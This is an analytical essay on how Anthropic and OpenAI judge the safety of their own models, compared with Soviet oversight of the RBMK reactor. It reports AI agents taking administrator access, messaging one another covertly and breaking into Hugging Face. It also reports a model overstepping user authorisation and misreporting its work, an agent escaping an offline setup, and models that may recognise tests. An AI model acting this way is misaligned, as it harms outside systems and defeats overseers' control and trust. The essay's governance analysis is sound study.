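In the log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits to four lapses in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Staff replaced a specified test without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and a test can show only what the testers draw out. The tests in one field did not follow the rule on leaving a sixfold margin before the danger level. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk. It reported them itself, which counts in its favour, but it also relaxed the rules involved in two of them, doubling the interval between tests to six months and dropping the numerical margin.

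### Who can object

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, the company's own specialists write a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release may go ahead. After approving the report, they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the directors. The policy contains no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer.

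The board and the trust need to approve a report themselves only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the danger. The trust can also demand an outside review of any report and must approve the reviewers. Unless the trust demands one, an outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would consider important.

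Anthropic's employees can object to a release but cannot block it. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted report. Any employee may report a suspected breach anonymously, and a complaint about the officer must reach at least one director. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own employees, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before moving to each next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The review before employee use includes an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model acts as its makers intend. OpenAI calls this evaluation "blocking", meaning that a model that fails it does not go forward.

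It is less clear who at OpenAI can overrule a decision to release. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and a Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" by the group and overseen by the committee, so it is unclear which decisions reach them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says that the team remains. Outsiders cannot settle this, because the team's organisation is an internal matter.

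### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a firmer rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the original commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not implement adequate safeguards before a model reached the next level.

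Anthropic dropped that promise in the version of 24 February 2026. It now separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to follow alone. It promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving models past the threshold for automated AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
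- Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic writes that it would still strongly consider pausing in that case, and in April it clarified that it remains free to pause.

Anthropic gave several reasons. The total risk depends on all developers, and careless ones would set the pace if the careful ones stopped. The thresholds were also far more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected, so crossing one did not produce evidence clear enough to persuade competitors or governments to act, and governments had moved slowly. One company might also be unable to meet the strictest requirements, since RAND, an American research institute, had called its highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not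 possible". Anthropic said it could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

These are serious reasons, and Anthropic stated them openly. But a promise to pause matters most when safeguards are late and rivals are close, and in that situation the new policy leaves the decision to Anthropic. The company also judges how close its rivals are and how good their safeguards look. It changed the policy before the old promise could bind it at the higher levels, though perhaps not long before. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming hard and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

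The February rewrite was the largest of several changes.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Stopped specifying its tests in advance | Fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too strict |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | Misuse by large numbers of users was the likelier danger |
| April 2026 | Let the trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None in the log |
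| May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | "to better track the threat model of concern" |
| July 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for automated AI research | Steady progress does not show that a runaway acceleration has begun |
| July 2026 | Guaranteed unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company |

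Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first had to apply it. The April 2026 change instead strengthened a check on the managers.

Since the July change, Anthropic counts the research threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which means that its rate doubles. If developers ordinarily use three times as much computing power each year and make training three times as efficient, the overall yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. The doubling must also be plausibly due in large part to automated research, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

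Since July, Anthropic has compared progress with its earlier pace, not with what would have happened without AI. If human research slowed to half its former speed and AI tools made up the difference, AI would have doubled the rate of progress, but the threshold would still not be crossed. Anthropic argues that a steady overall rate suggests progress will continue at that rate, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. The distinction is reasonable, but the same threshold also determines when outside review becomes compulsory and when the two promises to delay apply, so a narrower definition postpones all of them.

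### Claude Opus 5.5 and the weapons thresholds

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold for non-novel weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the threshold for novel weapons if it can replace scarce experts, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world, so that a well-funded team could develop a new weapon without recruiting such an expert. Anthropic has in mind weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

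In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model had reached the threshold for non-novel weapons but not the one for novel weapons. Because it reached the first threshold, the model is under safeguards that Anthropic has used since May 2025, including filters that block dangerous content and controls on which trusted users may bypass them.

Anthropic explained in February that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so these tests can no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low. They do not show that the risk is high either, because answering questions is different from making something work in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards where it was unsure.

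Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel weapons. The first version, added in March 2025, described abilities that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. The May 2026 version requires the model to substitute for an expert. A model could help a team a great deal without replacing the specialist it lacks, so in this respect the new threshold is harder to reach. Anthropic can fairly argue that scarce expertise is the main obstacle to making such weapons, and that a threshold should measure whether a model removes it. But a finding that a model falls short of the new threshold does not show whether it would have met the old one.

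Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 two days after this revision. It concluded overall that the model was no more capable than Anthropic's most capable existing model. The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 follows the same reasoning: Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low risk of acting against its makers' wishes. Relying on the older model's assessment saves work and is sound if that model was at least as capable in each dangerous field. However, comparing overall capability is a looser standard, and any mistake about the older model carries over to the new one.

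Anthropic cannot use this shortcut for a model more capable than all its others. Its *System Card* of 1 September 2026 describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 together, as two forms of one model that advanced the frontier. Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

Outsiders could therefore read the definitions, the dates they changed, the names and results of many tests, and Anthropic's reasoning. But the thresholds describe the abilities of the model without its safeguards, and outsiders could not repeat the tests on that version.

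### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

The top cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's framework is called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

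On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for its coming model, GPT-6 Astra. It was already dealing with an incident in July, when its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into another company's systems during a test. On 18 August, OpenAI described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) how the two developments together led it to strengthen the safeguards around training. It had paused some frontier training for two weeks, and it held back a larger run until 28 August.

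On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on an existing test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so the company built its own test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two flaws that nobody had yet reported. In assessments led by specialists, it also found ways through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

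OpenAI released Astra two days later. The Critical rating required stronger safeguards but did not prevent release, and OpenAI itself judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Only a small group of testers received the most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first, with access for other defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

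Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the same time, and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing required. OpenAI was also selling Astra, which it had just rated Critical, and on the day of the release its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

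OpenAI published more figures on the safeguards than on most internal decisions. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of the time and Astra 91.5 per cent. The share of attempts that got past the model itself therefore fell by about four-fifths, and OpenAI also had further filters in place. OpenAI also built a simulation inspired by the July incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. Based on this evidence, OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model to date".

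Astra's score of zero may mean that it learned to respect limits, or that it recognised the simulation as a test. Anthropic warns in its own policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, instead found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Both results can be true because the tests differed, but OpenAI's figures alone would have suggested that Astra, the newer model, was safer in every way.

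### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September it said it had shelved the release because the model did not meet its standards in internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking back. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done.

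Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on reporting its work to the user. Mint reports that the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to choose between this persistence and confidence that the model would not take unauthorised steps. Customers would want persistence, so the fault was partly a side effect of an improvement.

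Of the three cases, this one best supports internal review. OpenAI dropped a planned product because of its own test results, just before its annual developer conference. In November, it still listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it had held back.

Outsiders also knew the least about this case. The public learned of the decision through the *Wall Street Journal* and a few remarks by Jain. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, and that the report did not name them. Outsiders could not tell how much worse it did, or how far below the standard a model has to fall before OpenAI stops it. OpenAI publishes a system card when it launches a model, so it has no occasion to publish one for a model it holds back. The same is true of a second,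 unnamed model, which OpenAI deactivated without releasing. According to Fortune, that model played a key role in the July incident.

A model can also be dangerous when used inside the company, as OpenAI found during training on 20 September. Mint reports that an agent meant to work offline reached a public chatbot. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, testing and other work with tools for its most powerful models until it had added safeguards. By November it had concluded that it should train frontier models without a live internet connection.

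### Using AI models to check AI models

Developers increasingly measure their models with other models. In OpenAI's monitoring, automatic classifiers read a model's written reasoning and its actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. OpenAI also tests its sealed training systems by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble, including any caused by AI systems. It also uses its own models to measure how much of its AI research they lead, and publishes the result as an index.

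Developers have good practical reasons to use their own models as checkers. People could not read all the records, a weak attacker would be a poor test of a strong model's confinement, and the checker's verdicts can be compared with human judgement on a sample of cases. But a checker from the same company may share the faults of the model it checks, and if both overlook the same kind of behaviour, the record will look clean.

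Anthropic expects that once models can automate AI research, they may do much of the analysis behind a developer's safety case and may be skilled at deception. It recommends that developers then examine carefully whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. Anthropic describes this as a standard for all frontier developers, and does not promise to meet this and some of its other recommendations on its own.

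## Comparing AI developers with the Kurchatov Institute

A frontier AI developer fills the Kurchatov Institute's roles and also sets the safety rules and authorises use, two tasks the Soviet state left to other bodies.

| Function | The RBMK | A frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes the technology | Kurchatov Institute, with NIKIET | The developer |
| Holds the expertise | The same two institutes; few people elsewhere could calculate how the reactor behaved | The developer, its rivals, and a few outside evaluators and government institutes |
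| Sets the safety rule | The state, in the rules of 1973 and 1974 | The developer, in its own framework; some laws require it to have one |
| Tests against the rule | The two institutes, through their own calculations and measurements at start-up | The developer, with some outside testing |
| Authorises use | Three supervisory bodies and the Council of Ministers, after both institutes had approved the safety report | The developer's senior managers |
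| Investigates failure | A government commission that relied on the designers' experts; four years later, the Steinberg commission | The developer, with outside reviewers it invites |
| Speaks to the public | Aleksandrov, other officials and the delegation in Vienna | The developer, but also its critics, rivals and former employees |

The Soviet division of powers was weak in practice. The supervisory bodies signed the safety report without asking for the missing list of rule violations, and the inspectorate was not independent. But there was a national rule that investigators could later measure the design against. On the other hand, outsiders know far more about AI models than anyone outside the Soviet nuclear industry knew about the RBMK, though they may not be able to do much with that knowledge.

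### Who draws the comparison and who rejects it

Much of the writing that compares AI with nuclear technology is about weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works and sorted them into four groups: the early control of a new technology, strategy between states, international agreements, and safety regulation within a country. The comparison with the Kurchatov Institute belongs in the last group, which Hatz describes as relatively new. Several authors in this group want a single outside overseer for AI. One recommends "affirmative safety", a principle from nuclear regulation under which a developer must show that its activities keep certain risks below limits set in advance.

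Ioannis Sidiropoulos, a legal consultant writing in the Greek newspaper To Vima forty years after the accident, compares AI with Chernobyl. He argues that complex systems fail when incentives, information and decision-making no longer fit them. He sees similar tensions in AI, where companies compete on speed, outsiders cannot easily examine the models, and responsibility for failures is unclear. He adds that AI systems do not fail the way reactors do. Much of his article concerns data centres' electricity use, so his comparison is more about institutions in general than about how models are judged.

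Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) name three institutional causes that outside investigations of Chernobyl found: technical overconfidence, poor sharing of information, and no way to get contrary views heard in the Soviet oversight system. All three could occur in a private company.

People in the AI industry have used the comparison too. In *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Chen (2026) reports that a former safety lead at OpenAI wants releases of frontier models to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj also recommends learning from the nuclear industry.

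Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told the broadcaster NDTV that the head of an AI company, whom he did not name, had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case because it would make governments regulate AI. The Soviet response to Chernobyl gives little reason to count on a disaster having this effect. The government repaired the other RBMKs within months, but it publicly blamed the operators, and its own inspectorate did not correct that explanation for another five years.

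Critics of the comparison mostly have a different proposal in mind, an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, rejected the idea when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN secretary-general were promoting it. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argued that AI development already spans tens of firms and countries, so governments would find its spread much harder to limit. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons:

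- AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb.
- AI has no scarce ingredient like plutonium or enriched uranium that governments could control.
- A country either has nuclear weapons or does not, but the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

These are good objections to copying a system for stopping the spread of weapons. They do not affect the comparison with the Kurchatov Institute, because an organisation can be a poor judge of its own work whatever it makes. The AI Frontiers article recommends other models, including the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell the drugs they have developed and tested.

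AI's many uses are relevant, however. A power reactor does one job, so the RBMK's designers could try to list everything that might go wrong, but they still left out the accident that happened. Nobody could list everything that might go wrong with a model that customers use for programming, medicine and thousands of other purposes.

Hatz adds differences that authors often raise: private companies lead AI development, AI development moves faster than nuclear development did, and there is no shared view of AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. She argues that the comparison can still show what to avoid. Researchers at RWTH Aachen, a German university, similarly hold that nuclear history offers lessons but not a plan to copy.

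### What the two cases share

In 1986 nearly everyone who could calculate the behaviour of an RBMK worked for a body that had designed or approved it. Outside investigators of AI face a similar problem. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another research organisation. They had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

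The reviewers found this model an unreliable assistant. It made errors they did not notice for some time, and it often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose records it was reading. They could not rule out that it had misled them, but they thought that without AI help, a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. NIKIET similarly based its safety analysis on the Kurchatov Institute's calculation methods, which the head of the institute's own RBMK safety group later called wrong. Reviewers who depend on tools from the organisation they are reviewing may repeat its mistakes.

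In both cases, the interested party also decides whether its own product meets the rules. The RBMK's designers did this by omitting the list of violations. Anthropic is more open, since it publishes each change to its thresholds and usually gives a reason, but it still decides whether a model has crossed one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that an informed outsider can reach a different verdict. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

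METR, which had seen a private version of the risk report and other internal data, concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The disagreement concerns the field in which Anthropic had narrowed its threshold that same month. METR called it plausible, not certain, that the threshold had been crossed, so its finding does not prove that Anthropic was wrong.

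Changing a threshold is not suspicious in itself. The Aachen researchers point out that the lines between harmless and dangerous uses of nuclear technology came from political, legal and technical negotiation, not from the technology. It therefore matters who takes part. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that AI companies are now shaping the laws as well as their own policies. In one week of September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* objects that small developers would struggle to pay for such measures, and that none of them covers how companies isolate dangerous tests, although the July incident began with a failure of isolation.

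A company may gain from a good rule, so the companies' motives do not show whether a rule is good. The omission is a stronger criticism because anyone can check a draft law for it.

Warnings also tend to go back to the people who would have to act on them. After the 1983 measurements, the proposals to correct the RBMK's control rods went back to the organisations responsible for the reactor, and nobody carried them out. According to Wijk and colleagues' reconstruction, the sequence at OpenAI was much shorter.

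1. On 26 June 2026 agents gained administrator access to an internal software store. They were also using it to leave messages for one another.
2. On 4 July their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day.
3. OpenAI paused some tests and replaced the store with a clean copy. On 7 July it approved a restart.
4. By the evening of 8 July new agents were exchanging messages through the replacement. About 1,200 eventually used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

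Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws attention to this delay. OpenAI responded within days, whereas the defect in the RBMK's rods went uncorrected for more than two years. But the same organisation interpreted the warning, chose the repair and decided it was good enough. An outsider might have asked whether new agents would find another way to communicate. This is easier to see in hindsight, and the reviewers did not judge OpenAI's response because it was outside their remit.

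### What differs

A Soviet physicist who doubted the RBMK had no rival institute to join, and Dyatlov claimed that the Kurchatov Institute had pushed out a colleague who spoke up about the reactor. AI researchers can change employers, and some speak publicly when they leave. According to AI Central, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both of gambling with people's lives. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) reports that many other researchers publicly echoed his concerns.

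Competition has disadvantages too. Anthropic cited its rivals' behaviour as one reason for dropping its promise to pause. Rival companies can also make the same mistake, since they use similar methods. According to Millar, Google announced in September that its Gemini models had unknowingly broken into three companies' systems in May.

AI developers publish much more than the Soviet nuclear industry did. The RBMK's safety report was not public, while anyone can read a system card. Nevertheless, *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) finds that many companies reveal too little about their safety measures, tests and governance for outsiders to verify their claims or establish who is liable for harm. A court can examine an AI company's conduct, which the Soviet court of 1987 did not do for the RBMK's designers, but its ability to do so is limited because the company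 holds most of the evidence.

The press also works faster than it could in the Soviet Union. The METR and Redwood report appeared about six weeks after the attack. The next day the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the incident was much larger than previously believed. The Soviet public waited almost five years for the Steinberg commission's account.

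In other respects an AI developer is harder to supervise. Its investors expect a return, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public in November 2026, the month METR published its review of Anthropic's report. KSL says the offering could be the largest of its kind ever. The Kurchatov Institute had no shareholders, though the ministry it depended on wanted reactors and paid its staff bonuses.

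AI also changes much faster. The RBMK's basic design dated from 1967, so inspectors had almost two decades to find its faults. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's models as of 15 July sixteen weeks after that date, when the company had already released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Even a careful, independent review can therefore describe models that the company has replaced.

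AI also has no equivalent of the 1974 safety rules. The Steinberg commission could check the RBMK's design against each rule and count the violations, even though the designers had refused to give it their records.

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an online essay, begins with a 2021 remark by Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who called the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices a very foolish mistake. The essay follows it with an invented quotation in which someone insists on writing a specification, to make the point that almost nobody working on the alignment of advanced AI has said this. Developers publish their own thresholds and standards, but there is no detailed standard, accepted by all of them, that an inspector could use to declare that a model has failed.

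### Outside checks on AI developers

An outside check on AI can be as dependent as the Soviet inspectorate was, so it matters who pays for it, who sees the evidence and who could stop a release.

| Check | Who pays | Who sees the evidence | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | The British government | Its own testers, on models that developers provide | The developer |
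| METR and Redwood's report on the July incident | The reviewers, who took no payment from OpenAI | Three reviewers, within limits set by OpenAI | The developer |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report | METR, from donations | First only the report itself, later internal data as well | Anthropic |
| METR's staff inside Anthropic | METR; Anthropic supplies equipment and offices | Six METR employees, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Anthropic |
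| European Commission, under the AI Act | The public | The Commission and experts it appoints | The Commission, within the EU |

**Government testing.** The UK AI Security Institute does not depend on AI companies for its budget, and it showed that it will publish unwelcome results when it reported that GPT-6 Astra was more prone to unauthorised attacks than its predecessor. But the institute tests models by agreement with their makers and cannot forbid a release. A writer for Just Security, an American law and policy site, argues that government evaluations are not enough without a central system for reporting AI incidents, like the one for computer security breaches. Such reports would cover what models do in real use, which tests can only approximate.

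**The July incident.** OpenAI gave its reviewers much better access than Steinberg had. The three reviewers spent a total of six days at the company and received over a thousand complete transcripts. OpenAI had also promised a review with external advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee, and had brought in the security company CrowdStrike (OpenAI, 2026).

But OpenAI decided what the reviewers could examine. According to Fortune (2026), it asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. This excluded earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and removed some details of how the internal model had been trained and used. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's own 37-page report before publication and could not check its claims.

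Steinberg had worse access but could investigate a broader question. His commission examined how the designers chose the control rods and why the regulators accepted them, and much of its case against the designers rests on those findings. For an AI model, the equivalent question is what in its training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to cover this, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the proposed remedy would work. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

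The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic improved during 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto its publication, but did not do so or redact anything. For the November review, METR received internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers when Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected the findings.

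Those redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates of how quickly Anthropic's research was accelerating. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded "We redacted a lot" in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. The second reason is a safety argument and may be sound, but readers cannot test it without the redacted information.

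METR does not accept payment from the companies it evaluates, but they give it access to models and let it use them for free. METR uses the models for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Its work would therefore be harder if a company stopped cooperating, even though METR is funded by donations.

**Evaluators inside the company.** In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting permanent outside evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the arrangement announced on 15 October, under which six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish assessments without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model design. The announced terms don't give them the right to block a release.

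*There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times, likens such evaluators to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. American nuclear companies founded the institute after the Three Mile Island accident so that their experts could inspect one another's plants. The writer, who sits on the institute's advisory board, credits it with making the industry safer. He argues that it succeeded because the industry supplied the best experts, and that reviewers who do not know what to look for "can be worse than nothing".

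He also separates learning about risks, which is the institute's job, from imposing binding rules and penalties. A state regulator imposed these on American nuclear plants. AI companies have more freedom, and he thinks governments can no longer credibly threaten to intervene. The Trump administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves, according to KSL.

The United States, like the Soviet Union, built its nuclear industry first and gave it an independent regulator later. American power stations had been running reactors since the 1950s, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons* dates the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to little more than a decade before Chernobyl. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* is therefore too generous when it cites American nuclear regulation as an example of foresight and claims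 that the country built an independent regulator alongside the technology.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that AI Central calls the first state framework for independent AI auditing. OpenAI had dropped its opposition to four California bills that week. The FRONTIER Act, a proposal in Congress, would license outside experts to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the act by comparing it to financial auditing, where a public company does not certify its own accounts.

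Financial auditing also has a weakness to avoid, because companies normally pay their own auditors. An auditor has some reason to resist its client if the state can withdraw its licence. Hatz describes a mixed scheme in which private auditors check a company's governance and security under public supervision, while a public body tests the models whose failure would be most dangerous. Neither kind of audit would stop a release unless the law prohibited release after a bad result.

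The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to demand documents about a general-purpose AI model and evaluate the model directly or through independent experts. The Commission can require the provider to restrict the model's availability on the European market, or to withdraw or recall it, and can fine a company that does not comply. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

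Authority over products would have done little to prevent the July attack on Hugging Face, because about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to sell. An outside body would have needed the authority to stop an experiment inside the company. Soviet nuclear stations were supposed to clear major decisions with outside bodies, though nobody at Chernobyl did so for the turbine test. OpenAI restarted its experiments on 7 July without needing outside permission.
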